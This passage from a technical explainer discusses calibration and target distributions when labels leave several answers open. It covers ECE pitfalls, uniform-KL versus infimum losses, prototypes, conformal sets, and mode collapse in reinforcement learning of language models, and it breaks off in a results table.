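The first row is close to what we would expect. A network that predicts every digit with full confidence but can only guess among the confusable digits gets half of the 1s and 2s right and a third of the others, or about 40% overall, so its ECE should be about 60%. An ideal model would have a confidence of 1/2 for the 1s and 2s and 1/3 for the rest, and an average entropy of 0.94.

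Averaging has the lowest ECE, but it also had the most help, because the experimenters gave it the true symmetry group. They gave uniform-KL the consistent set for every label, which in this task contains exactly the digits that the labels can't distinguish. BEARS and diffusion used the program only to compute the probability of the observed label, and had to find the ambiguity through training. The comparison measures how much it helps to use a known symmetry directly, but doesn't show that the symmetry could be found from data.

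Some of the smaller gaps mean little. Uniform-KL and diffusion are indistinguishable after four epochs, since their standard deviations are about three points. The result for longer diffusion training comes from the best of 21 settings that kept label accuracy high, and part of its remaining error comes from estimating each prediction from 1,000 random draws. Even if the true distribution is uniform, one answer will appear slightly more often than the others by chance, which raises the measured confidence by about 1.4 points in this task.

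The ensemble results may underrate BEARS. The experimenters wrote their own version, in which the KL term compares a new network with the average of only the previous ones, which removes the cap of log t. If the earlier networks give an answer almost no probability, the term can give a very large reward to a new network that makes that answer likely, even when it contradicts the label. That could explain why the stronger setting ruined both label accuracy and the calibration of the digit 0. The entropy under that setting was 1.65, close to log 6, or 1.79, the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all six digits. The ensemble's best setting preserved label accuracy, but its ECE has a standard deviation of 6.3 points over only four ensembles.

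### Calibrated but useless

High label accuracy and a low ECE mostly go together in the six-digit task, but not in a second experiment from the same paper. This experiment uses a variant of XOR in which the two concepts are whether each of two digits is odd, and the label is 1 if exactly one digit is odd. The ordinary model is independent, and there were again 20 runs.

| Method | Label accuracy | ECE on odd or even |
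|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 97.0% | 53.9% |
| The same models, averaged over the swap | 97.0% | 1.3% |
| Independent, uniform-KL | 50.1% | 1.6% |
| Diffusion, longer training | 93.6% | 6.0% |

The independent model trained with uniform-KL has learned nothing. Its label accuracy is 50.1%, its entropy is at the maximum of 0.693, and its predictions are the coin toss described earlier. Its ECE is still almost as low as averaging's, because about half the digits are odd and a confidence of 0.5 therefore matches its accuracy. This low ECE is expected in theory, unlike the unexplained 28.7% in the 2025 experiment.

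ECE can also fail to reveal a mistake in the averaging method. The experimenters averaged the 20 ordinary models from the six-digit task over several wrong groups.

| Digits treated as interchangeable | Label accuracy | ECE on 0 | ECE on confusable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and separately 3, 4, 5 (correct) | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 1, 2 only | 99.6% | 0.3% | 37.9% |
| 0, 1, 2 and separately 3, 4, 5 | 83.5% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
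| All six | 47.8% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| 0, 3 | 84.2% | 0.3% | 53.7% |

Treating 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2 gives a lower ECE on the confusable digits than the correct group does. Given an image of a 1, the model assigns a probability of about 1/3 to each of 0, 1 and 2, and a random choice among the three would be right a third of the time. Confidence therefore still matches accuracy, even though the model no longer distinguishes 0 from 1 and 2. Its accuracy on images of 0 falls from 99.7% to 37.3%.

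Any drop in label accuracy is proof of this mistake, because averaging can't change label accuracy if every relabelling preserves the labels. The test can't detect a group that is too small, which leaves label accuracy at 99.6% while the network remains overconfident about 3, 4 and 5. Only concept labels would show that error.

### Near-ties and divided runs

ECE compares confidence with the accuracy of the top answer, so it is unreliable when several answers have almost the same probability. After averaging, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are exactly equal. Software usually picks the first of the tied answers in the list, so it would score every 3 as right and every 4 and 5 as wrong. For the six-digit task, the experimenters instead used *tie-aware* scoring. If k answers tie for first place and one of them is correct, the prediction counts as 1/k correct, which is the average score for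 choosing among them at random.

Tie-aware scoring applies only to exact ties. Methods that learn an even spread through training come close to a tie but rarely reach one, so a tiny preference usually decides the whole score. For example, in the odd-or-even task, 11 of the 20 ordinary models had swapped odd and even. The experimenters divided the 20 models into two plain ensembles of ten. The ensemble with six swapped models had an ECE of 58.9%, while the one with five had an ECE of 0.5%.

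In the first ensemble, the average gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.6, which is much closer to an even spread than any single member's prediction. But the top answer is nearly always wrong, so accuracy is close to zero and the ECE is close to 60%. Averaging all 20 models, which split 11 to 9, still gave an ECE of 53.2%. A single confident model that had learned the correct concepts by luck would have an ECE near zero. By ECE alone, that model looks far better than the ensemble, even though the labels don't justify its certainty.

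This is also why an average over runs can mislead. On the odd-or-even task, the ordinary models had a mean ECE of 53.9%, but each model's own ECE was close to either 0 or 100%, because each had learned either the correct concepts or the swapped ones, with an average confidence of 0.98. The mean mainly reflects how many runs learned the swapped concepts. A method that made every model moderately overconfident could have the same mean.

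Diffusion's label accuracy of 93.6% on this task also averages over runs that learned and runs that didn't. Two of the 20 runs never learned XOR and stayed at 50%, so the other 18 averaged about 98%. With only five epochs of training, 12 of the 20 runs failed to learn the labels. Those 12 were well calibrated because their predictions were uniform for every input, while the eight that did learn had an average ECE of 14.0%. Including the failed runs in that average would have lowered it and made the method look better calibrated.

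We therefore have to read the measures together for each individual run. The next table shows the pattern each kind of model produces. The last column compares the model's entropy with the entropy of a uniform distribution over the answers that the labels can't distinguish.

| Model | Label accuracy | ECE on ambiguous concepts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of one mapping | High | Near 0 or very high, depending on the run | Much too low |
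| Has learned nothing | At chance | Low | Equal or too high |
| Spreads over too many answers | Reduced | Often low | Too high |
| Shortcut-aware | High | Low | Equal |

Evaluations should also report ECE on the concepts that the labels determine, because a method can achieve good calibration on the ambiguous concepts by making the model unsure of everything.

Most developers can't compute the ECE column, because it requires labelled concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require them. A developer trains several networks until all of them predict the labels well, then measures the entropy of their average concept prediction. If each network is confident but the average is not, the networks have learned different mappings, so the labels do not determine the concepts. If the networks agree, the labels may still not determine the concepts, because all the networks may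 have learned the same shortcut.

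## Whether an even spread is the right target

Most of the methods compared so far treat an even spread of probability as ideal when the labels leave several answers open. This ideal comes from minimizing the worst possible error, a cautious way to handle ignorance. It is less suitable when other examples identify the answer, or when some answers are much more common than others.

### The smallest worst case

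Suppose we know that the true answer lies in a set Y with k members, and we know nothing else. Let t be the unknown true distribution over Y, q our prediction, and q_min the smallest probability that q gives to any member. Then

KL(t||q) = Σ t_i log(1/q_i) − H(t) ≤ log(1/q_min)

with equality when the least likely answer is certain to be true. Since q_min can't exceed 1/k, the worst case is at least log k, and only the uniform distribution achieves that value.

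With two answers, the bound is 0.69. A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has a divergence of 0.01 if the first answer is true, but 4.61 if the second is true.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*. They also show that the uniform distribution minimises the average divergence if the possible true distributions average to uniform. That condition already assumes that no answer is more common overall, so the worst-case result is more informative.

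They apply the idea to small programs that each guess the labels of a whole data set. They give equal probability to every assignment of labels under which most of the programs beat chance. A network trained to approximate the average of these assignments was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method, averaged over 14 data sets. This even spread is over labellings of the whole data set, so it already takes all the examples into account, whereas Uniform-KL spreads probability over the answers to one example at a time.

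Symmetry is a second reason for an even spread. If swapping two answers leaves all the evidence unchanged, a method that uses only the evidence must give them the same probability. In XOR MNIST, swapping 0 and 1 changes no label, so (0,1) and (1,0) must get half each. Averaging over relabellings relies on the same principle.

The worst-case argument can apply where the symmetry argument doesn't. In MNIST-Half, the labels are consistent with reading a 2 and a 3 as (2,3), (3,2) or (4,1). No rearrangement of the digits that preserves the labels turns one of these readings into another, so symmetry doesn't determine how to divide the probability. The worst-case argument still gives each reading a third of the probability.

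Both arguments also depend on what we count as one answer. Nine ordered pairs of digits sum to 10, so an even spread gives (5,5) a probability of 1/9. If the order doesn't matter, there are only five pairs, and (5,5) gets 1/5. A developer has to decide what counts as one answer before choosing a uniform target.

### When other examples identify the answer

An even spread is justified over the confusion set, the answers that remain possible after we have used all the evidence. Uniform-KL spreads probability over the consistent set, which can be larger. If the confusion set has k′ members and the consistent set has k, the divergence from the even spread over the confusion set to the even spread over the consistent set is log(k/k′).

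For the sum 5 in MNIST-Half, the consistent set also contains (1,4), which no mapping assigns to a 2 and a 3, so the extra divergence is log(4/3), or 0.29. In Traffic Lights, the extra divergence is log 3, or 1.10, for every pair that obeys the rule, which is why uniform-KL lowered the autoregressive model's concept accuracy there.

The earlier example of one input labelled {A, B} and then {A, C} shows the problem most clearly, because only A fits both labels. Likelihood training minimises

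−log(p_A + p_B) − log(p_A + p_C)

which reaches zero only when A has all the probability. Uniform-KL has a target of (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the first label and (1/2, 0, 1/2) for the second. Its minimum is the average of the two targets, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

| Prediction for A, B and C | −log S, both labels | Uniform-KL, both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.24 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

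More labels of this kind don't help. At the minimum of uniform-KL, an answer in every label set has a probability equal to the average of 1/k over those sets, so with two candidates per label it stays at 0.5 however many labels there are. That answer still ranks first, because any answer missing from some of the sets gets a smaller average. A user who needs only the top answer loses nothing in principle, although a narrow lead can disappear in training, as it did in the earlier test with ten overlapping labels. But the probabilities are too low to rely on, since with two candidates per label the model would be right every time with only 50% confidence.

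### Average and infimum losses

Partial-label learning has a long-running version of this disagreement. Suppose ℓ(z, y) is the loss for answering z when the truth is y. The *average loss* of z is its mean loss over the candidates in the label set, and the *infimum loss* is its lowest. In ordinary classification, where every mistake has a loss of 1, the infimum loss is zero for any answer in the set.

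In *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020) call a task non-ambiguous if, for every input, exactly one answer belongs to all the label sets that can occur with that input. If that answer is the correct one, minimising the infimum loss gives the same solution as training on the true labels. They also prove that their estimator approaches this solution as the amount of data grows.

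The average loss has no such guarantee when some mistakes cost more than others. In their example, confusing b with c costs 2 and any other mistake costs 1. The truth is c. The label set is {a, b, c} five times in eight, and {c}, {a, c} and {b, c} once each. Spreading each label evenly over its candidates gives c a probability of 11/24 and a and b 13/48 each, which leads to these expected costs:

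| Answer | Expected cost under the even spread | Expected infimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| b | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| c | 0.81 | 0 |

The even spread gives c the highest probability but makes a look like the safest choice, because it leaves some probability on b, which the labels {c} and {a, c} have already ruled out. Worst-case reasoning, which takes the highest cost over each label's candidates separately, also selects a.

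In Cabannes and colleagues' experiments, the average and infimum losses did equally well on classification data when wrong candidates were equally likely to appear with every label. The infimum loss did better when they added wrong candidates only to examples of the most common class. It also did clearly better in a regression task where measurements often gave the size of a number but not its sign. There, the average loss led to predictions near zero, halfway between the positive and negative candidates, even though the true value had to be one of the two. *Partial-Label Regression* (2023) also objects that false candidates can overwhelm the true one in the average.

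A follow-up paper, *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates* (Cabannes, Bach and Rudi, 2021), shows how quickly overlapping labels can identify the truth. If half the labels for a kind of picture are "feline" and half are "orange with black stripes", the animal is a tiger. The proposed algorithm chooses one candidate for each example so that similar inputs agree. It can choose a wrong candidate only if that candidate appears in the label sets of all the neighbouring examples. If the candidate has a 1/2 chance of appearing in each set, it has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in all of ten sets. The expected error therefore falls exponentially with the amount of data if the task is non-ambiguous and the classes are well separated. However, the search for the right candidates is not convex, so in practice it depends on good heuristics.

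These theorems don't apply directly to neurosymbolic prediction, where one program can't give the same input overlapping labels. The task is therefore ambiguous by this definition whenever k is greater than 1, even in Traffic Lights, where the labels do identify the digits.

### Averaging without the logarithm

The loss for a single candidate matters as much as the averaging. The logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so under uniform-KL a model can never afford to abandon a false candidate. If we replace −log p with 1 − p, the total loss for the labels {A, B} and {A, C} becomes

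2 − p_A − p_B/2 − p_C/2

and its minimum gives A everything. But for the label {A, B} alone, the loss is 1 − S/2, which doesn't depend on how the model divides S.

Generalised cross entropy, (1 − p^a)/a with a between 0 and 1, is a compromise. With a = 0.7, its minimum is an even spread of 0.5 each when the label {A, B} is the only evidence. For the two overlapping labels, most of the probability goes to A, which gets 0.83, while B and C get 0.08 each.

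Lv and colleagues tested averaging with this loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It often matched or beat PRODEN, a leading method that gradually identifies the true label among the candidates, while averaging with the logarithmic loss did poorly. They add that all modern identification methods treat the candidates roughly alike at the start of training, and that using a bounded loss for the first epochs improved such methods further. An even spread can be a useful starting point, then, even if it is the wrong final target.

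They also say that identification assumes each input has one fixed answer, whereas averaging allows the same input to have different answers on different occasions. When answers do vary, averaging recovers the right frequencies only if the label sets happen to reflect them.

### Uneven base rates

An even spread can also be wrong when the labels don't narrow down the answer any further. Suppose two answers fit a label and the first is correct 90% of the time. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) then has an expected loss of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1). In general, if k answers fit a label and their true frequencies are t, the expected loss of an even spread is log k − H(t) higher than that of predicting t.

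A developer who knows the frequencies can use them as the target instead of u, but this is riskier than the even spread if the frequencies may be wrong. If the second answer is actually true 90% of the time, predicting (0.9, 0.1) gives an expected loss of 2.08, three times that of the even spread.

Base rates can even remove a reasoning shortcut. In an XOR MNIST data set, both the correct mapping and the swapped one fit the labels. But if we know that 80% of the images show zeros, the swapped mapping is no longer plausible, because it would classify 80% of them as ones. Uniform-KL doesn't use this information.

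### Training the model to commit

Some researchers train models to be more certain. In 2005, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed training classifiers to make low-entropy predictions on unlabelled examples. They assumed that examples of one class form a cluster. A boundary that runs through a cluster makes the predictions for many examples uncertain, so lowering the entropy pushes the boundary into the empty space between clusters.

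Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, adapt this to logical rules. Lowering the entropy of the whole prediction can make a network confident of something the rule forbids. With probabilities of 0.25 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.70 for the excluded answer C, for example, it would favour C. They therefore minimise only the entropy of r, the shares of S that the acceptable answers receive, and combine this with the semantic loss:

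−log S + λ H(r)

where λ sets the weight of the entropy. This loss rewards exactly what the reversed penalty for unevenness, KL(r||u), discourages.

The added term still changes the logits after the model has satisfied the label. If S is 1 and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the semantic loss doesn't change the logits, but a step of size 1 on H(r) raises the leading answer's logit by 0.097 and lowers the other's by the same amount. On XOR MNIST without concept labels, this would only make the network certain of an arbitrary mapping sooner.

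Ahmed and colleagues report that the added term made predictions more accurate, and more likely to satisfy the rule, on four tasks. In all their experiments, at least some training examples were labelled with the full correct answer. The network learns from those examples which answer goes with which cluster, and lower entropy then extends that knowledge to the unlabelled data. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) restates the argument with the same assumption about clusters. The case for commitment is therefore strong when some examples are labelled with the correct answer, but it doesn't apply to a network that has only ambiguous labels.

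### One labelled image per concept

If a few labels can resolve the uncertainty, a developer may do better to collect them than to model it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a few labelled images to build a prototype of each concept. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. A concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled images, and a new image gets a high probability for the concept if its point is close to the prototype. The network also trains on the ordinary labels through the logical program.

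If all images of a 4 form one cluster, labelling one of them identifies the whole cluster. Under that assumption, Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image of those concepts. The table gives the concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog. Before ordinary training began, the pretrained version was trained on the same labelled images, along with more than 150 altered copies of them in the first two tasks.

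| Training | MNIST-Even-Odd | Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) | BDD-OIA (driving scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining on labelled images | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The first two tasks needed only one labelled image per concept. On Kand-Logic, most of the gain came from the labels themselves, since pretraining did almost as well. BDD-OIA was much harder. Even with 126 fully annotated scenes, prototypes reached only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the improvement may be due to chance. Real road scenes probably don't form such neat clusters.

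Leaving concepts without any labelled images also lowered the score on Kand-Logic, from 0.94 to 0.65 for one concept and to 0.42 for two. Labelling many images of only a few concepts does not make up for leaving the others unlabelled. On MNIST-Even-Odd, DeepProbLog scored 0.01 with labels for every 4 and 9, and 0.01 with an entropy bonus and no concept labels. Using both raised the score to 0.96.

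Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) combine prototypes with a spread over several answers in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Their method, Soft-PNet, keeps a list of concept combinations that fit the label and gives each one a weight proportional to

p_i^(1/γ)

where p_i is its probability according to the prototypes. The network then trains towards the weighted average. A very large γ gives the uniform target, γ = 1 gives the target that likelihood training uses, and a γ near zero selects the leading combination. The formula is the same as for the meritocratic loss, with β = 1/γ, but here the leading answer is ahead because it resembles a labelled image, not because of random initial weights.

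On MNIST-Even-Odd, Soft-PNet classified 96.4% of the digits correctly. In the same experiment, prototypes with the semantic loss reached 85.4%, and an earlier method that searches the consistent set without labelled images reached 27.3%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for prototypes with the semantic loss, so it is uncertain which of the two prototype methods is more accurate.

In a further test, the system had to classify small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. The full method classified 89.8% of the boards correctly. Accuracy fell to 59.9% without the prototypes, and to 50.6% when the method kept only one candidate combination per board. Even with labelled images as a guide, training worked much better when the method didn't settle on a single combination early on.

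### Returning several answers

A system can also give its user a list of answers instead of a probability for each. *Conformal prediction* produces lists that contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It needs a calibration set, which contains examples with known answers that the model didn't train on. With 99 such examples, the procedure for 90% coverage is as follows:

1. Score each example by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer.
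2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however overconfident, if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. It applies to average coverage over all inputs, so coverage can be lower on difficult ones.

Overconfidence makes the lists longer. Suppose an independent model on XOR MNIST has swapped 0 and 1 and is 99% sure of each digit. As in the earlier example, it gives the true pair less probability than either forbidden pair, so a list that includes the true pair has to include all four. A shortcut-aware model could return just the two pairs that fit the label.

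Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use logic to shorten such lists in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. Their method, COCOCO, builds one list of labels and another of concept combinations. It then removes every combination that produces none of the listed labels, and every label that none of the listed combinations produces. If the program is correct and each list starts with 90% coverage, each keeps at least 80%.

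When DeepProbLog was trained on MNIST-Even-Odd without concept labels, its top guess was the true digit pair in only 13% of cases. The first list of concepts contained all 100 pairs, so it gave the user no information. COCOCO shortened the lists to 12.13 pairs on average, and they contained the true pair 90% of the time. Because the first list excluded no pair, the shorter one contains exactly the pairs that add up to one of the listed sums. For a user, this amounts to an even spread over the consistent sets of the plausible labels.

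Lists can be more useful when the concepts are partly known. On chest X-rays, with concept labels in training, COCOCO reduced the average list from 5.30 symptom combinations to 2.90, while coverage fell from 91% to 83%. A variant lets the user set a maximum length. With limits of two labels and five combinations, the lists contained the right label 91% of the time and the right combination 89%.

However, conformal prediction needs concept labels for its calibration set. On a task like MNIST-Even-Odd, a developer who has those labels could use ten of them as prototypes and probably remove most of the ambiguity. Lists make more sense where ambiguity would remain even with prototypes, as in medical images that fit several diagnoses.

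### Choosing a target

The right target depends mainly on whether the task has one true answer and whether the available evidence can identify it.

| Situation | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Any acceptable answer will do | A high total S; the split matters only if the user wants variety |
| One answer is true, and other examples identify it | A loss that can settle on one answer, such as −log S |
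| One answer is true, and a few concept labels would identify it | Concept labels or prototypes, followed by commitment |
| The evidence can't identify the answer, but we know the base rates | The base rates within the confusion set |
| The evidence can't identify the answer, and we don't know the base rates | An even spread over the confusion set |

A developer who doesn't know which situation applies has to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose a system can either act on its best answer or ask a person. Asking has a loss of 1, a wrong action has a loss of C, and a correct action has a loss of 0.

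Suppose asking has a loss of 1 and a wrong action has a loss of C. If two answers are equally likely and the model is falsely certain of one, it acts and is wrong half the time, for an average loss of C/2. When C is greater than 2, this is C/2 − 1 more per case than if it had asked. If the evidence identifies the answer but uniform-KL has left the model with a confidence of 0.5, the model asks every time when C is greater than 2, an unnecessary loss of 1 per case. The two mistakes are equally bad at C = 4. False certainty is worse when C is higher, and needless doubt is at least as bad when C is lower.

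## Answer sets too large to list, and language models

A uniform target is easy to compute for the nine digit pairs that sum to 10. But if two numbers of up to 15 digits must sum to 10^15, there are almost 10^15 valid pairs, too many to add up the loss over at every training step. Language models have the same problem, because a request can have a huge number of valid answers.

### Estimating the loss from samples

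Uniform-KL is, up to a constant, an average over the consistent set, so a developer can estimate it from a few consistent answers chosen uniformly at random. For the sum 10^15, the developer can pick the first number at random between 1 and 10^15 − 1 and subtract it from the sum to get the second.

Many programs have no such shortcut. A program can encode any logical formula, and finding even one answer that satisfies a formula is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this makes sampling consistent concepts NP-hard too. Counting the answers is #P-hard, which is at least as difficult, since a count above zero shows that an answer exists.

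For some rules, a compiled circuit solves both problems. Knowledge compilation rewrites a rule as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, arranged so that a single pass counts the answers. Traffic Lights, for example, becomes "red is off, or red is on and green is off". The first branch leaves green free, so it contains two answers, and the second contains one, for a total of three. To sample uniformly, we choose the first branch with probability 2/3 and, if it is chosen, toss a fair coin for green. For other rules the circuit can become too large, and van Krieken and colleagues warn that such methods can be hard to scale to programs with many concepts.

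The semantic loss has a related difficulty, since it requires computing S for the current network. A circuit can compute S for an independent model, but for an autoregressive model, even a compact circuit doesn't generally make S easy to compute. Uniform-KL needs only the probabilities of the sampled answers, which an autoregressive model computes directly. The samples don't depend on the network, so a developer can prepare them before training.

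### Biased samples

If the sampler produces some answers more often than others, the network learns to give those answers higher probability. The negative log-likelihood is a proper loss, so if the sampler produces answer i with probability s_i, the average loss is lowest when the network's distribution p equals s. For example, suppose at most one of ten lights may be on. A natural sampler goes through the lights in order and tosses a fair coin for each until one comes on. It turns on the first light in half of its samples and the tenth in about one in a thousand, whereas the uniform target gives each of the eleven allowed states a probability of 1/11.

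A developer who knows s_i can correct the bias by weighting each sample by 1/s_i. Rare answers then get very large weights, which makes training noisy. Weighting also cannot restore an answer the sampler never produces.

Often the only practical sampler is the network itself. Zombori and colleagues give the example of translating spoken instructions into computer commands. Running a sequence shows whether it has the right effect, but there are too many acceptable sequences to list. The developer can instead sample sequences from the current model, keep the acceptable ones and train on those. In that case s_i is p_i/S, the target that the semantic loss uses.

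*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that averaging the gradient of the log-probability over a model's own correct samples gives the gradient of log S, where S is the total probability of the correct answers. A developer who takes fresh samples after every small step therefore gets a model that concentrates its probability on one correct answer. A developer who samples only once, and trains on those samples until the loss stops falling, gets a model that keeps the starting ratios between the correct answers, so neither procedure makes them equally likely.

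### One token at a time

A language model writes an answer token by token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let N(w) be the number of acceptable answers that begin with the text w. A uniform target over whole answers gives the next token v the probability

N(w followed by v) / N(w)

so each token's target is proportional to the number of acceptable answers it leaves open.

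Suppose the acceptable answers are the numbers from 1 to 10, written digit by digit. Two of them begin with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/10 and any other digit from 2 to 9 with probability 1/10. After a 1, the model should stop or write a 0 with probability 1/2 each. Making each choice of token uniform would give a different result:

| Target | First digit is 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 10 |
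|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over answers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uniform over tokens at each step | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The model also needs a token that marks the end of an answer. Without one, "10" could never be more probable than "1", because every text that begins with "10" also begins with "1".

A developer can use this target without counting completions. Ordinary likelihood training on uniformly sampled complete answers produces the right proportions for every token. For example, if the answers are the numbers 1 to 10 and each digit is a token, 1 comes first in two out of ten samples on average, because both 1 and 10 start with it.

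### Random numbers and baby names

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, applied this method to three chat models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Gemma and Llama-2 each gave 5 a probability of over 60%. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models towards a uniform distribution over the ten numbers.

They also asked the models for random English first names. They wanted the distribution to match real babies' names rather than be uniform, so they trained on 200 names sampled from American birth records. The table gives the results from 1,000 answers per model.

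| Model | Entropy of numbers, before | After | Different names, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 1.16 | 2.28 | 170 | 442 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 1.07 | 2.29 | 129 | 490 |
| Mistral (7B) | 1.88 | 2.30 | 225 | 479 |

The maximum entropy for ten numbers is log 10, or 2.30, so the tuned models were almost perfectly uniform. A sample from the birth records contained 714 different names. Most of the names that the tuned models produced were not among the 200 in the training set, so the models had not simply memorized those names.

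The effect also carried over to new tasks. After fine-tuning on six kinds of random choice, such as fruits and dates, Llama-2 wrote more varied fictional biographies. Before fine-tuning, 764 of 1,000 characters were born in 1985 and 966 were women. Afterwards, these numbers fell to 211 and 762. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat models, hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues note that the method needs a set of valid outputs to train on, so it doesn't directly suit open-ended writing, where the number of valid answers is practically infinite.

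### A reward for any correct answer

Reinforcement learning needs only a program that checks answers. The model writes several answers to a question, each correct one earns a reward of 1, and training raises the expected reward. The expected reward is S, and its gradient is

∇S = S × ∇log S

For a single question, this points in the same direction as the gradient of log S, so reinforcement learning with very small steps follows the same path as likelihood training, but more slowly. In the earlier example, where A has probability 0.25, B has 0.05 and the excluded answer C has 0.70, the pushes on the logits are 0.175, 0.035 and −0.210. Each is 0.3 times the push from −log S, and A again gains five times as much as B.

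Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting drift. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j grows at the rate

(p_i − p_j)(1 − S)

This is the same winner-take-all effect, and better exploration doesn't remove it, because the formula already assumes that the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability.

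When a model trains on many questions, the factor S also changes how much weight each one gets. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the weight it would have under likelihood training. Tajwar and colleagues correct this with MaxRL, which averages over only the correct samples. They compared it with GRPO, a common method that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems.

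Reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt while reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this a central paradox of training with checkable answers. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO showed this decline. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the first attempt, and in seven of eight comparisons it had a higher chance of success over many attempts than both GRPO and the original model. This gain more likely comes from MaxRL's extra weight on hard questions than from spreading probability over the correct answers to a question, since its ideal gradient is still that of log S.

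### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With weight β, training then maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(p||p_ref). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known optimum of this objective, in which the probability of answer y with reward R(y) is proportional to

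p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, for any β. Like the Libra loss, the penalty therefore keeps an initial preference without enlarging it. This is sensible when the preference carries information, as it does in pretrained models' short answers, which are mostly well calibrated, but not when the preference is arbitrary.

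To equalise the good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called MARA. It takes the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every good answer y the reward

R(z) + β log(p_ref(z) / p_ref(y))

The added term cancels p_ref(y) in the optimum, so all good answers get the same probability. The table shows the result of each objective in the earlier example, if the starting model is also the reference and β is 0.1. B's extra reward under MARA is only 0.16.

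| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With the KL penalty | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| With the KL penalty and MARA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to respond to a request for a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both answers. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model preferred. The optimum never reverses the reference model's preference, so it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. A more plausible cause is that 2 gained a lead by chance, the lead grew during training, and the penalty was too weak to correct it. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and the answers were valid as often as in ordinary training.

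The results were more mixed on creative questions, where a second model scored the answers of Qwen3-1.7B. The better version of MARA produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO produced 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But by a measure based on meaning, its answers were no more varied than GRPO's and less varied than the original model's.

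If rewards differ even slightly, a small β concentrates the optimal distribution on the answer with the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when two answers are equally probable under the reference model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, a common setting. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar bound for whole solution strategies. By that bound, if a strategy has a reference probability of 10% and a reward advantage of 0.05 over all others, its optimal probability is at least 94% at β = 0.01.

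### FlowRL on mathematics problems

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to match a distribution instead of maximising reward. The target is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β now gives the reward more influence. A small extra network estimates the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This target has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. Among correct answers of equal length, it keeps the reference model's probability ratios, so it isn't uniform over the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15, but their loss divides the log-probabilities, and not the reward, by the answer's length in tokens. For an answer of n tokens, this corresponds to a penalty weight of roughly 1/(15n), which is below the usual 0.001 for any answer longer than about 67 tokens.

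They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across six mathematics benchmarks and the percentage on one of them, AMC 2023. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Average, 7B | Average, 32B | AMC 2023, 7B | AMC 2023, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
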